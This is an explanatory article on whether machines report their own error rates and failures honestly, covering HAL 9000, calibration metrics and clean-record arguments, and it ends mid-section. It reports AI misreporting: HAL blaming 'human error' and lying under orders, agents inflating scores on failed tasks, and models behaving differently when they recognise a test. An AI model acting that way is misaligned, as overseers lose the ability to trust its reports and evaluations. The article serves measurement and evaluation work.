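# How honestly machines report their own reliability: stated error rates and the blame for failures

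## What a machine says when it describes its own errors

A self-report is any statement a system makes about its own performance, errors, actions or the causes of its failures. Simple machines have made them for decades through page counters and fault codes. Systems that use language make them in full sentences, on almost any point a user asks about, and people rely on these statements when they decide how far to trust the machine. The best-known example is the fictional HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

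### HAL's two claims

During the voyage to Jupiter, a BBC interviewer asks HAL whether its responsibility for the crew ever causes it any lack of confidence. HAL replies that "No 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information", and calls the whole series "foolproof and incapable of error". Later, HAL reports a fault in the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna that keeps the ship in contact with Earth, and predicts that the unit will fail completely within 72 hours. The mission commander, Dave Bowman, replaces it with a spare, but diagnostic tests find nothing wrong with the original. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Mission Control then radios that a twin 9000 on Earth has looked at the same data and that HAL appears to have made a mistake.

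Bowman asks HAL to explain the discrepancy. HAL answers, "It can only be attributable to human error," a line that Filmsite's *2001* and Shmoop's *2001* transcribe identically. Bowman's crewmate Frank Poole then asks whether there has ever been even the most insignificant computer error in the series, and HAL says there has been none whatsoever.

The astronauts are less sure. In a pod where they believe HAL cannot hear them, Bowman grants that the 9000 series has a perfect operational record, and Poole says this sounds "a little like famous last words". Bowman points out that HAL itself proposed reinstalling the unit, which would be the surest way to prove HAL wrong. "It would be if he knew he was wrong," says Poole. The crew never completes that test because HAL kills Poole outside the ship. The case against HAL's prediction therefore rests on the diagnostics and the twin, which are strong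 but not conclusive evidence.

The blame differs from the film's in an earlier draft screenplay, found at The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, with pages dated November and December 1965. There, HAL faults the antenna units and the astronauts' test gear, and invites Bowman to look up its spotless service record. Bowman replies that the record "doesn't prove that you're right now". Mission Control says that errors of this type are "not unknown" in the latest 9000s, so the series has no perfect record in the draft. Later a unit does fail, or seems to, and Bowman apologises. The differences between draft and film are unsurprising, because Kubrick and the actors devised most of the dialogue aboard Discovery on set, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *2001*.

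In the film, HAL makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about an error rate, the share of a system's tasks or answers that an outside check finds wrong. HAL says this rate is zero for its whole series. The second is an attribution, a statement of what or who caused an outcome. HAL says the cause lies outside the computer.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. Suppose that another 9000 once got a docking calculation wrong, and that this time a technician in Houston fed the twin the wrong data. Then the record claim is false and the attribution is right. Now suppose that the series had made no earlier errors, and that a corroded sensor on the antenna sent HAL bad readings. The record claim is still true, since HAL reasoned correctly from what it had, but "human error" is false because no person did anything wrong. Both claims are false if HAL misjudged a working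 unit, as Houston suspects.

HAL offers no evidence about the AE-35 to show that the error was human. It infers this from the 9000 series' perfect record. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous USC ICT page on film computers, puts the two lines side by side, calling the first the most unreasonable AI research claim of all time and treating the second as HAL's disclaimer for any inaccuracy. The joke has a serious point, because a machine that blames someone else for every discrepancy will keep a clean record however often it errs.

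### Five kinds of self-report

HAL's prediction about the AE-35 concerns a piece of equipment, but its boast in the interview and its explanation afterwards are self-reports. They cover two of the five kinds of self-report that matter for machines in ordinary use.

| Kind | Everyday example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | A translation app states that it gets 98 sentences in 100 right | A bilingual reader marking a large sample of its past work |
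| Forecast of success | Before merging two spreadsheets, an assistant puts its chances at 90% | Results from many jobs with the same forecast |
| Confidence in one answer | An app labels a photo "foxglove, 80%" | A botanist's verdict on many photos labelled 80% |
| Claim of completion | A chatbot replies that it has booked a table for seven o'clock | The restaurant's own bookings |
| Explanation of a failure | A printer's display gives a bad cartridge as the cause of a blank page | Changing the cartridge and printing again |

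The right-hand column describes the ground truth, which is what happened as established without relying on the system's own account. This is much easier to establish for some kinds than for others. One phone call can confirm the restaurant booking. A single failed spreadsheet says little about a 90% forecast, since one such job in ten should fail. Only comparing stated confidence with actual frequency over many jobs (calibration) can show whether the forecast was accurate. Explanations are the hardest to check, because the outcome alone doesn't reveal its cause. Someone has to change the suspected cause, hold everything else constant and see whether the failure goes away.

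*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) formalizes the general comparison. For a model M and an input x, g(x; M) is the property of interest, such as how often M gets a certain kind of sum right, measured by running M on x or on several related inputs. M's own statement of that property, given in a separate run, is r(x; M). The self-report is accurate to the extent that r matches g. Because g depends on M, the correct answer to "How often do you get such sums right?" differs for each model and can't be found in a textbook, unlike the answer to an ordinary factual question.

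### What a self-report can rest on

The simplest basis for a machine's report of its own errors is a log. A printer's page count is trustworthy because a counter advances with every sheet. An error count is harder to trust because the log contains only the errors that somebody or something noticed. In a chess game against Poole, for example, HAL announces a winning line that places its queen on "Bishop Three" when, as Filmsite points out, the correct description is Bishop Six. Poole looks at the board briefly, agrees and resigns, and nobody records the error.

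A system can also base its report on an automatic check that it runs at the time, such as a program that tests the code, a checksum on a copied file, or a confirmation number from the booking service. These checks are one form of self-monitoring, which is how a system detects its own errors. The detection rate is the share of real errors that self-monitoring catches. A check can catch only the errors it covers, so code can pass every test its author thought of and still fail in real use.

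A system with neither a log nor a check can still guess at its own reliability. A model that has learned from a great deal of text about which problems people find hard may give itself a low chance of solving a hard problem and be roughly right. When a model forecasts its own performance, it often has little else to go on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it. Every model tested had an average estimate higher than the share of tasks it solved.

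The remaining possibility is that a model's stated confidence draws on its internal states, which might differ between right answers and wrong ones. This would give the model an advantage over outsiders in judging its own work. How far present models have such access is disputed, and at least one experiment found no sign of it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models to predict both their own and each other's correctness on exam questions, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own.

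The wording of a report does not reveal which of these lies behind it. "Finished, everything works" reads the same whether the system ran a full set of tests or none. *AgentTime* (2026) asked AI programming systems to score their own finished work without access to the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 percentage points too high on average and gave high scores even to failed tasks. Opus 5, a newer model, mostly rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. On one task, two models reported that the work had gone badly but still guessed a score of around 70%, when the official tests gave 7% and 14.5%.

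### Why a language model has no count of its mistakes

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, using billions of numerical settings called weights. To train it, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights until its predictions improve, then train it further towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces a reply by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. *AgentTime* ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Codex, which are agents for writing software.

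A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an error in one conversation leaves no trace in the model that answers the next. Often the error isn't recorded anywhere else either, because the user never notices it or leaves without reporting it. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and give them back to the model, but these notes cover only one user, and nobody has marked the answers right or wrong.

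If someone asks a chatbot how often it makes mistakes and it replies "about 5% of the time", it has no record of its own errors to base that figure on. The number may echo published test results in the training text, probably for older models, or it may come from the developer's instructions. It may also be the sort of number that tends to follow such a question. If a developer measured the error rate properly and gave the model the result, the answer would have some value, but the model would be repeating someone else's measurement.

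The same gap underlies apologies and explanations for past conduct. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* reports that ChatGPT apologized for urging a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, in an invented conversation from "last month". The chatbot could not have remembered giving that advice. It would also have no memory of advice it did give in an earlier conversation it cannot access, so an apology for that advice would be no better grounded.

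If a model's track record is built from its own grades of its answers, any errors in the grading carry over into the record. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) compared models' answers in pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer better 73% of the time, but by the ground truth it was better 66% of the time. Weaker models underrated themselves. A larger record might help if someone other than the model did the grading. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the researcher Oppenheimer speculates that a chatbot might judge itself better after "thousands or millions of trials".

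An agent is better able to describe its own errors within a single job, because the text it reads includes the commands it issued and the output that came back. A statement like "I ran the tests and two failed" can therefore be based on a real record. But on long jobs, the text may become longer than the model can take in at once, and the software then drops or condenses the earlier part.

### Inaccurate and dishonest

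HAL's explanation, "human error", is probably wrong, judging by the diagnostics and the twin. This does not mean HAL is lying, because a liar presents a statement as true while believing it is false. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) quotes a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* in which HAL has begun to make mistakes but, "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms", would have denied it. The philosopher Dennett distinguishes two forms of duplicity, deceiving oneself and deceiving others, and Clarke's sentence fits the first.

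In the 1965 draft, Poole asks HAL whether the mission has any purpose beyond continuing the space programme and adding to knowledge of the planets, and HAL says it has none. An expert on Earth later tells Bowman that HAL was lying, because its programmers had instructed it to lie about this for security reasons. He suspects that the conflict between this instruction and HAL's "truth programming" caused the trouble over the antenna. If he is right, HAL lied about the mission under orders and later made a mistake about the antenna that it could not detect.

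Research on AI systems distinguishes honesty from accuracy. *Truthful AI* (2021) and *Representation Engineering* (2023) call a statement truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, also judges honesty by comparing statements with beliefs, but it uses "accuracy" for the match between belief and ground truth. For someone relying on a machine's report about itself, the sense of "accurate" that matters is whether the statement itself matches the ground truth.

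An agent can be honest but wrong, as when it misreads its test results and reports success. It can also lie and turn out to be right, if it registers a failure but reports success anyway, and the test was broken.

Judging how honestly a machine reports its reliability therefore takes two tests, one of honesty and one of accuracy. Clarke's HAL passes a test of honesty alone while the crew is in mortal danger. As Poole sees in the pod, HAL's willingness to have the unit put back is good evidence that it is sincere, but not that it is right. On a test of accuracy alone, a liar that happens to say something true passes, and a false report doesn't show what needs repair. Better checks are the remedy for a sincere mistake, but they may do nothing about a lie if the system already has the right answer and withholds it. A lie calls for examining whatever made lying advantageous.

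The honesty test is harder to run because the tester has to find out what the system believes. *Truthful AI* considered it unclear whether systems of its day, such as GPT-3, had beliefs at all. *MASK* uses a modest notion of belief and looks for consistency in a model's responses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" when they cannot. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) simply assumes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than repeating a false belief it has learned.

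Some would drop the distinction, at least in public. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison wants to warn users bluntly rather than debate linguistics. James Hendler, a computer scientist interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You*, says that an AI system has no desires or intentions beyond those people give it, and that whether it lies is a matter of definition. Willison's warning is enough for a user about to act on a chatbot's answer, but it is less useful to an engineer, who needs to know which of the two faults to look for.

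*Truthful AI* has a term that fits the chatbot's "about 5%" better than "lie" or "sincere mistake". A negligent falsehood is, roughly, a false statement that the system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be wrong. If the model has no view of its error rate, the number is hardly a lie, and "sincere mistake" suggests that the model had a view that was wrong. A chatbot can avoid this negligent falsehood by answering that it has no count of its errors.

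## How to measure whether a self-report is accurate

A chatbot can state an error rate without having counted its errors, so checking that rate requires an independent count. The tester chooses a set of tasks, determines which ones the system gets right, collects the system's own estimates, and compares them with the results. A mistake at any step can make the system look better or worse at judging itself than it is.

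### From tasks to a comparison

The tester should choose the tasks before seeing any results, since dropping the ones that contradict a forecast can make almost any forecast look accurate. The tasks should also resemble the work people will give the system.

Evaluators usually check code by running tests that the system never saw, and they check trivia answers against a reference. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. It is therefore fairer to compare a forecast of "70%" with the model's success rate over thirty attempts at the same task than with the result of a single attempt.

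A model's forecast of its own success must not depend on the result of its attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* therefore collected forecasts and solutions in separate runs. Some models write out long hidden reasoning before they reply and could have solved the task there before giving a forecast, so the study set their reasoning allowance to zero.

It also matters when a system gives its estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents for the chance that a software repair would succeed. Some agents gave an estimate before the repair, when they could read the code but not run or change it. Others gave estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, or after looking at the finished repair. The early estimate is a forecast, while the late one is close to a claim that the repair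 is complete, so a system may be good at one and bad at the other.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

Much of the present method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They began with multiple-choice questions, gave each option a letter, and read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter. The letters keep the model from spreading its probability over "Washington", "George Washington" and every longer version of the same answer. In this format their largest models were well calibrated, but both accuracy and calibration fell when "none of the above" replaced the last option.

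For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer together and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Without worked examples, the model gave typical answers a P(True) close to 50%, which is not much help. It did better after seeing examples and several of its own attempts at the same question.

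"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tests whether a model can estimate, from the question alone, the probability that it knows the answer. This estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", comes from an extra output added to the model and trained on the results of thirty attempts per question. After training on trivia, it separated known from unknown trivia questions well, but it was not much better than chance on a story-completion test. Accurate estimates on one kind of task are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another.

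P(IK) might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. Three years later, *Generalized Correctness Models* tested for this kind of advantage and did not find it.

Testers now have four main ways of getting a confidence:

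- They can ask for a percentage, either along with the answer or after it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also let models choose phrases such as "almost certain", and converted these to percentages using a survey of 123 people.
- They can read the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the fragments of the answer, so that a long answer doesn't score low merely for being long.
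- They can ask whether the answer is true and read P(True).
- They can put the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, collect 50 answers and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

Only the percentage is a self-report in the ordinary sense, because the model states it. The probability of an answer and the agreement between answers are measurements a tester takes of the model, and P(True) falls in between. These measurements still help in judging self-reports. If agreement separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stated percentage does, the model contains information about its reliability that its statements leave out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*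 (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Its experiments found one signal of accuracy inside models and another that governs stated confidence, and the directions of the two signals were almost unrelated.

### Four scores

Here, q is the stated chance of success on a task, and y is the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The overconfidence gap is the average of q minus the average of y. A system that reports 80% confidence on average and succeeds on 60% of its tasks has a gap of 0.20. The gap is easy to compute and explain, but too much confidence on some tasks can cancel out too little on others.

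Expected calibration error (ECE) is a partial remedy. The tester sorts the tasks into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, often ten of them. If a bin holds n of the N tasks, with average stated confidence c and a share a that succeeded, then

ECE = the sum over all bins of (n/N) × |a − c|.

An ECE of zero means that confidence matches the success rate in every bin, but a system can achieve this without being able to tell an easy task from a hard one. Tian and colleagues point out that a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always states 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

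The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged.

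The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A system that states 90% scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A system that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose that a system really believes its chance is p but states q. It expects to succeed with probability p and pay (1 − q)², and to fail with probability 1 − p and pay q². Its expected penalty is

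p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The choice of q doesn't affect the term p(1 − p), and the term (q − p)² is smallest when q = p. The system therefore does best by stating exactly what it believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward a system for stating its actual belief. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability q and the outcome y (1 or 0), a system whose actual belief was 60% would have an expected penalty of 0.6 − 0.2q. That is lowest at q = 1, so the system would do best to claim certainty. This matters a good deal if developers use the score in training. A proper scoring rule rewards a system for stating its actual belief, but that belief can still be wrong.

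### Three invented systems

Take three invented systems that each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 60.

| System | What it states | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on 50 tasks, of which 40 succeed; 30% on 50 tasks, of which 20 succeed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | about 0.71 |
| C | 100% on every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

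System B reports a 90% chance of success on tasks where it succeeds 80% of the time, and a 30% chance where it succeeds 40% of the time. It is 10 points off in each half, so its ECE is 0.10, but the errors are in opposite directions and cancel, so the gap is zero. Its Brier penalties are 40 × 0.01, 10 × 0.81, 20 × 0.49 and 30 × 0.09, which add up to 21, or 0.21 per task.

Pairing each of the 60 successes with each of the 40 failures gives 2,400 pairs for AUROC. The success has the higher confidence in 40 × 30 = 1,200 of them, and the two are tied in 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,700 / 2,400, or about 0.71.

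If the user can turn tasks down, System B is more useful than System A, even though A is perfectly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* offered models work contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. On those terms, a user who trusts A or C takes every task and makes $60 − $40 = $20. A user who trusts B takes only the tasks marked 90% and makes $40 − $10 = $30. If a failure costs $2, a task is worth taking only when its chance of success is greater than two in three. A's user then takes no tasks and makes nothing, C's user loses $20, and B's user makes $20.

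B's calibration is also easy to correct from outside. Anyone with its record can read "90%" as 80% and "30%" as 40%, which brings ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. Relabelling can't make A or C distinguish one task from another. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar with a real system, GPT-5.2-Codex. Rescaling the estimates it gave after its repairs cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but this kind of rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so it couldn't improve the AUROC, which was only 0.58.

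For tasks that get the same estimate q and have an actual success rate p, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures poor calibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains within the group. The penalty is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for A, 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 for B and 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 for C. B has the lowest penalty because sorting its tasks reduces the remaining uncertainty by 0.04 compared with A, which outweighs the 0.01 added by its poorer calibration.

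Calibration still matters. A's individual statements are more accurate than B's, and someone who sees a single "90%" from B, with no record to correct it by, will expect too much.

### How the method and the wording change the result

Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with base models, which haven't been further trained to give answers people prefer. They briefly tested one model that had this training. It looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting a single setting to flatten its probabilities largely fixed this.

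Tian and colleagues found that chatbots' stated confidence was often better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated answers. On 1,000 trivia questions, the percentages that ChatGPT stated had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for agreement among ten answers and 0.164 for P(True), which they also estimated from repeated answers. Asking for two guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE of the stated percentages to 0.050. But on questions that invite common misconceptions, the stated percentages had an ECE of 0.389 with one guess, and the alternatives were worse.

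In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues compared models' confidence with their accuracy, counting answers with the same meaning as one answer. Nearly all base models that answered at once, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, but many models with further training were overconfident. The researchers suggest that base models are calibrated because ordinary training should already have made any easy reduction in prediction error. For example, a model that put 70% of its probability on one meaning, but was right only 60% of the time, could reduce its error by lowering that share. This part of the theory is partly conjecture, but it also predicts that calibration should fail when the model cannot tell, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to reach.

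Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition, and base models did become miscalibrated when they reasoned through maths problems. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even though only a weak plurality of attempts reached it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend among base models answering open questions directly.

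Comparisons between methods can depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured its probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 tests. It was 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. The AUROC of these probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so on average they did better than the answer probabilities after the bare question and worse after the original prompt.

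*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that when models stated their confidence as a percentage, just three values, mostly round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. A scale from 0 to 20 worked a little better than 0 to 100. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), rewording the request for confidence changed the stated figure more than rewording the request for an answer did. One model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but answered that it didn't know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?"

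Wording does not always have a large effect. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, using two equivalent wordings, and the replies had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the models ranked the questions similarly under both wordings, but the correlation would be the same if one wording had raised every estimate by ten points.

Kaddour and colleagues show why a tester needs to check both calibration and the ability to tell good repairs from bad ones. When they told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a repair worked, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates dropped by almost the same amount for good repairs (0.11) as for bad ones (0.12), so the agent had become less confident without getting better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates dropped by 0.08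 for good repairs and 0.16 for bad ones, which suggests that it did get better at this, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A result such as "this model is overconfident" should come with the exact prompt and method. Kim and Kang recommend checking confidence under the prompt people will use in practice, which seems right.

### What can spoil the measurement

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. If a single bin held all of B's estimates, their average of 60% would match B's success rate, and the ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others put an equal number of estimates in each. For the same GPT-5.2 replies to a set of exam questions, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with equal widths and 0.051 with equal numbers. Estimates cluster at round values, so a few bins hold nearly all of them, which makes the choice of bins matter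 more. But when Kim and Kang compared two methods, changing how they calculated ECE moved the result by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for changing the prompt. The Brier score and AUROC need no bins.

Small samples are a more serious problem. A perfectly calibrated system that states 60% on ten tasks will succeed on exactly six of them only about a quarter of the time, so its measured ECE will usually be above zero by luck alone. If 100 tasks are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated system will typically show an ECE of around 0.1, the same as B's. Small samples also make AUROC imprecise. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts, with a 95% interval from 0.50, which is no better than a coin toss, to 0.75, which is fairly useful. An overconfidence gap of 30 or 40 points is far too big to be luck in a sample of this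 size, but a difference of a few points between two methods could easily be luck.

Mistakes in the ground truth also distort the measurement. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a system that is always right and always states 100% confidence will appear to have an overconfidence gap of 0.05. Strict grading has a similar effect when it rejects a correct answer for its phrasing. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference, which avoids marking some correct answers wrong but adds the judging model's errors. When Kim and Kang switched from lenient to exact matching, measured accuracy on the same answers fell by about 11 points.

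Luck can also make a model appear to have partial knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four.

Finally, a system may behave differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts such remarks but warns that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware of the test. This work concerns behaviour in general, so a change in stated confidence is a risk to check for, but it has not yet been established.

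*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests a way to check whether a system reports its reliability differently under test. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute took real tasks from their colleagues' use of Claude Code and ran summarised versions through their testing software. This helps separate the effects of the task from those of the test environment. A tester could collect the system's forecasts in both settings and compare them. If it gave lower estimates under test than in ordinary work on the same tasks, a good expected calibration error (ECE) from the test would not show how well calibrated its estimates to users are.

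## Why a claim never to have erred counts against the system

Testing a system against an outside check measures its error rate directly. Often nobody has run such a test, and the only evidence is the system's own clean record, as with HAL's claim about the 9000 series. The value of that record as evidence depends on how many of its own errors the system would have detected.

### Errors made and errors reported

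On average,

errors reported = errors made × detection rate.

A program that makes 200 mistakes and catches 90% of them reports about 180. If it catches only 1%, it reports about two and looks far more reliable. A report of zero mistakes can mean that the program made none, or that it made many and caught none of them.

The equation assumes that the report includes every detected error. If the system or the company that runs it withholds some, the reported count falls further.

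Almost any system that does complicated and varied work makes some errors. When such a system reports none, it is usually more likely that it failed to detect its errors than that it made none. The claim is therefore a reason to doubt the system's self-monitoring and anything else it reports based on that monitoring. It isn't evidence that the system makes more errors than other systems.

### How much a clean run can prove

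Suppose for the moment that somebody would notice every error. A system has done n tasks without one, the tasks are independent, and its true error rate is p. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n tasks without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 tasks without an error, the upper bound is 1%, since a system that fails once in a hundred tasks would still complete all 300 correctly about one time in twenty. To support a claim of one error in 100,000, the system would need to complete 300,000 tasks without an error.

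If the monitor catches only a share d of the errors, a run of n tasks with no reported errors limits only p × d, where p is the true error rate, and the upper bound on p rises to 3/(n × d). After 300 tasks with no reported errors, that bound is 1.25% if the monitor catches 80% of errors and 20% if it catches 5%. If the monitor catches none, a clean run of any length puts no bound on p.

The tasks must also be independent. If the program's weakness is handling other invoice formats, 300 invoices in the same format are closer to one trial than to 300.

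### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a system has done 1,000 tasks and reports no errors. Before seeing this record, a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the system is nearly perfect and a 99% chance that it errs on 1% of tasks. If it does err that often, the buyer considers it equally likely to have a good monitor or a poor one.

| System | Error rate | Detection rate | Chance of reporting no errors | Probability before the record | Probability after it |
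|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 1 in 100,000 | any | at least 0.99 | 1% | about 3% |
| Ordinary, good monitor | 1% | 80% | 0.0003 | 49.5% | about 0.05% |
| Ordinary, poor monitor | 1% | 5% | 0.61 | 49.5% | about 97% |

With the good monitor, each task has a 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 chance of producing a reported error, so the chance of no reported errors in 1,000 tasks is 0.992^1000, or about 0.0003. With the poor monitor, that chance is 0.9995^1000, or about 0.61. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a clean report and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the nearly perfect system, this gives a probability of 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0002 + 0.3002), or about 0.03.

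The clean record triples the chance that the system is nearly perfect, which counts in its favour. But it barely changes the buyer's estimate of the error rate, which falls from 0.99% to 0.97%. It mainly changes the buyer's view of the monitor, which probably misses 19 errors in 20 and will keep missing them. If the system had reported eight errors instead of none, the buyer could be almost certain that it had the good monitor. Its error rate would be no better, but the buyer could trust its next report more.

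The result depends on the priors and the length of the record. If the buyer starts with a 50% chance that the system is nearly perfect and 25% for each of the other two possibilities, the clean record raises the first chance to 77%. With the original priors and 10,000 clean tasks instead of 1,000, the chance that the system is nearly perfect rises from 1% to 73%, because even a poor monitor would probably have caught an error by then.

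Knowing how good the monitor is makes the most difference. If an independent test had already ruled out the poor monitor, the same 1,000 clean tasks would raise the chance that the system is nearly perfect from 1% to 97%. A seller who wants credit for a clean record should therefore show how well the system catches errors.

The example treats errors and detection as independent, which makes many real systems look better at catching their errors than they are. A program that misreads a contract and then checks its own summary will probably misread the contract again. Its detection rate may be high for typing slips but close to zero for misreadings, and most of its errors may be misreadings.

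### When a clean record is good evidence

A simple device, such as a printer's page counter, can deserve a high prior probability of being reliable. It has few ways to fail, and most of them, such as jamming, are easy to see. An empty fault log is therefore no reason to suspect its self-monitoring.

Mathematical proof can also replace a track record. Formal verification proves that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input, tested or not. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, fed random programs to compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code. In CompCert, whose central part has a proof of correctness, they found such errors only in the parts the proof didn't cover. A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification,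 so a verified program can still do something nobody wants.

The argument also fails when someone other than the system counts the errors. If a bank reconciles every payment against the receiving bank's books, the claim "no misdirected payments this year" depends on that reconciliation, and the payment system's own detection rate hardly matters.

A claim never to have erred may be easy to believe if it is narrow. One example is "This program has never put a list of under 100 names in the wrong order," because a few lines of code can check each result completely. The same program's claim never to have made a mistake of any kind would be harder to believe.

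### Planting errors to measure detection

A tester can estimate the detection rate by planting known errors among the real ones and counting how many of the planted errors the system finds. Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed this method for computer programs in the early 1970s, and it became known as error seeding.

Suppose a tester plants 50 errors in a system's work and asks the system to review it. The system flags 10 of the planted errors and 4 of its own, so it has caught 10/50 = 20% of the planted ones. If it catches its own errors at the same rate, it made about 4 / 0.2 = 20 and missed about 16 of them.

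The estimate is rough, because catching 10 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 11% to 33%. That uncertainty alone puts the number of real errors between 12 and 36, and the count of 4 also depends partly on chance.

Seeding a system's work with known errors helps show how much weight to give its report of no errors. If the system flags 40 of the 50 planted errors and none of its own, its detection rate is 80%. The chance of it missing two real errors is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so it probably made one at most. If it flags only 2 of the 50, its detection rate is about 4%, and it would have a 5% chance of missing every real error even if it had made 73.

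This method depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones, and they tend to be easier. A tester can swap two digits in a table in seconds, but inventing a plausible misunderstanding of what the table was for takes much more work. If the planted errors are too easy to find, the method overstates the detection rate and understates how many real errors remain. The system also mustn't detect which errors are planted, or that it is being tested, if that would make it search harder.

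### Few reports in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals ask doctors and nurses to report incidents that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and researchers then read the patients' notes to find incidents that staff didn't report.

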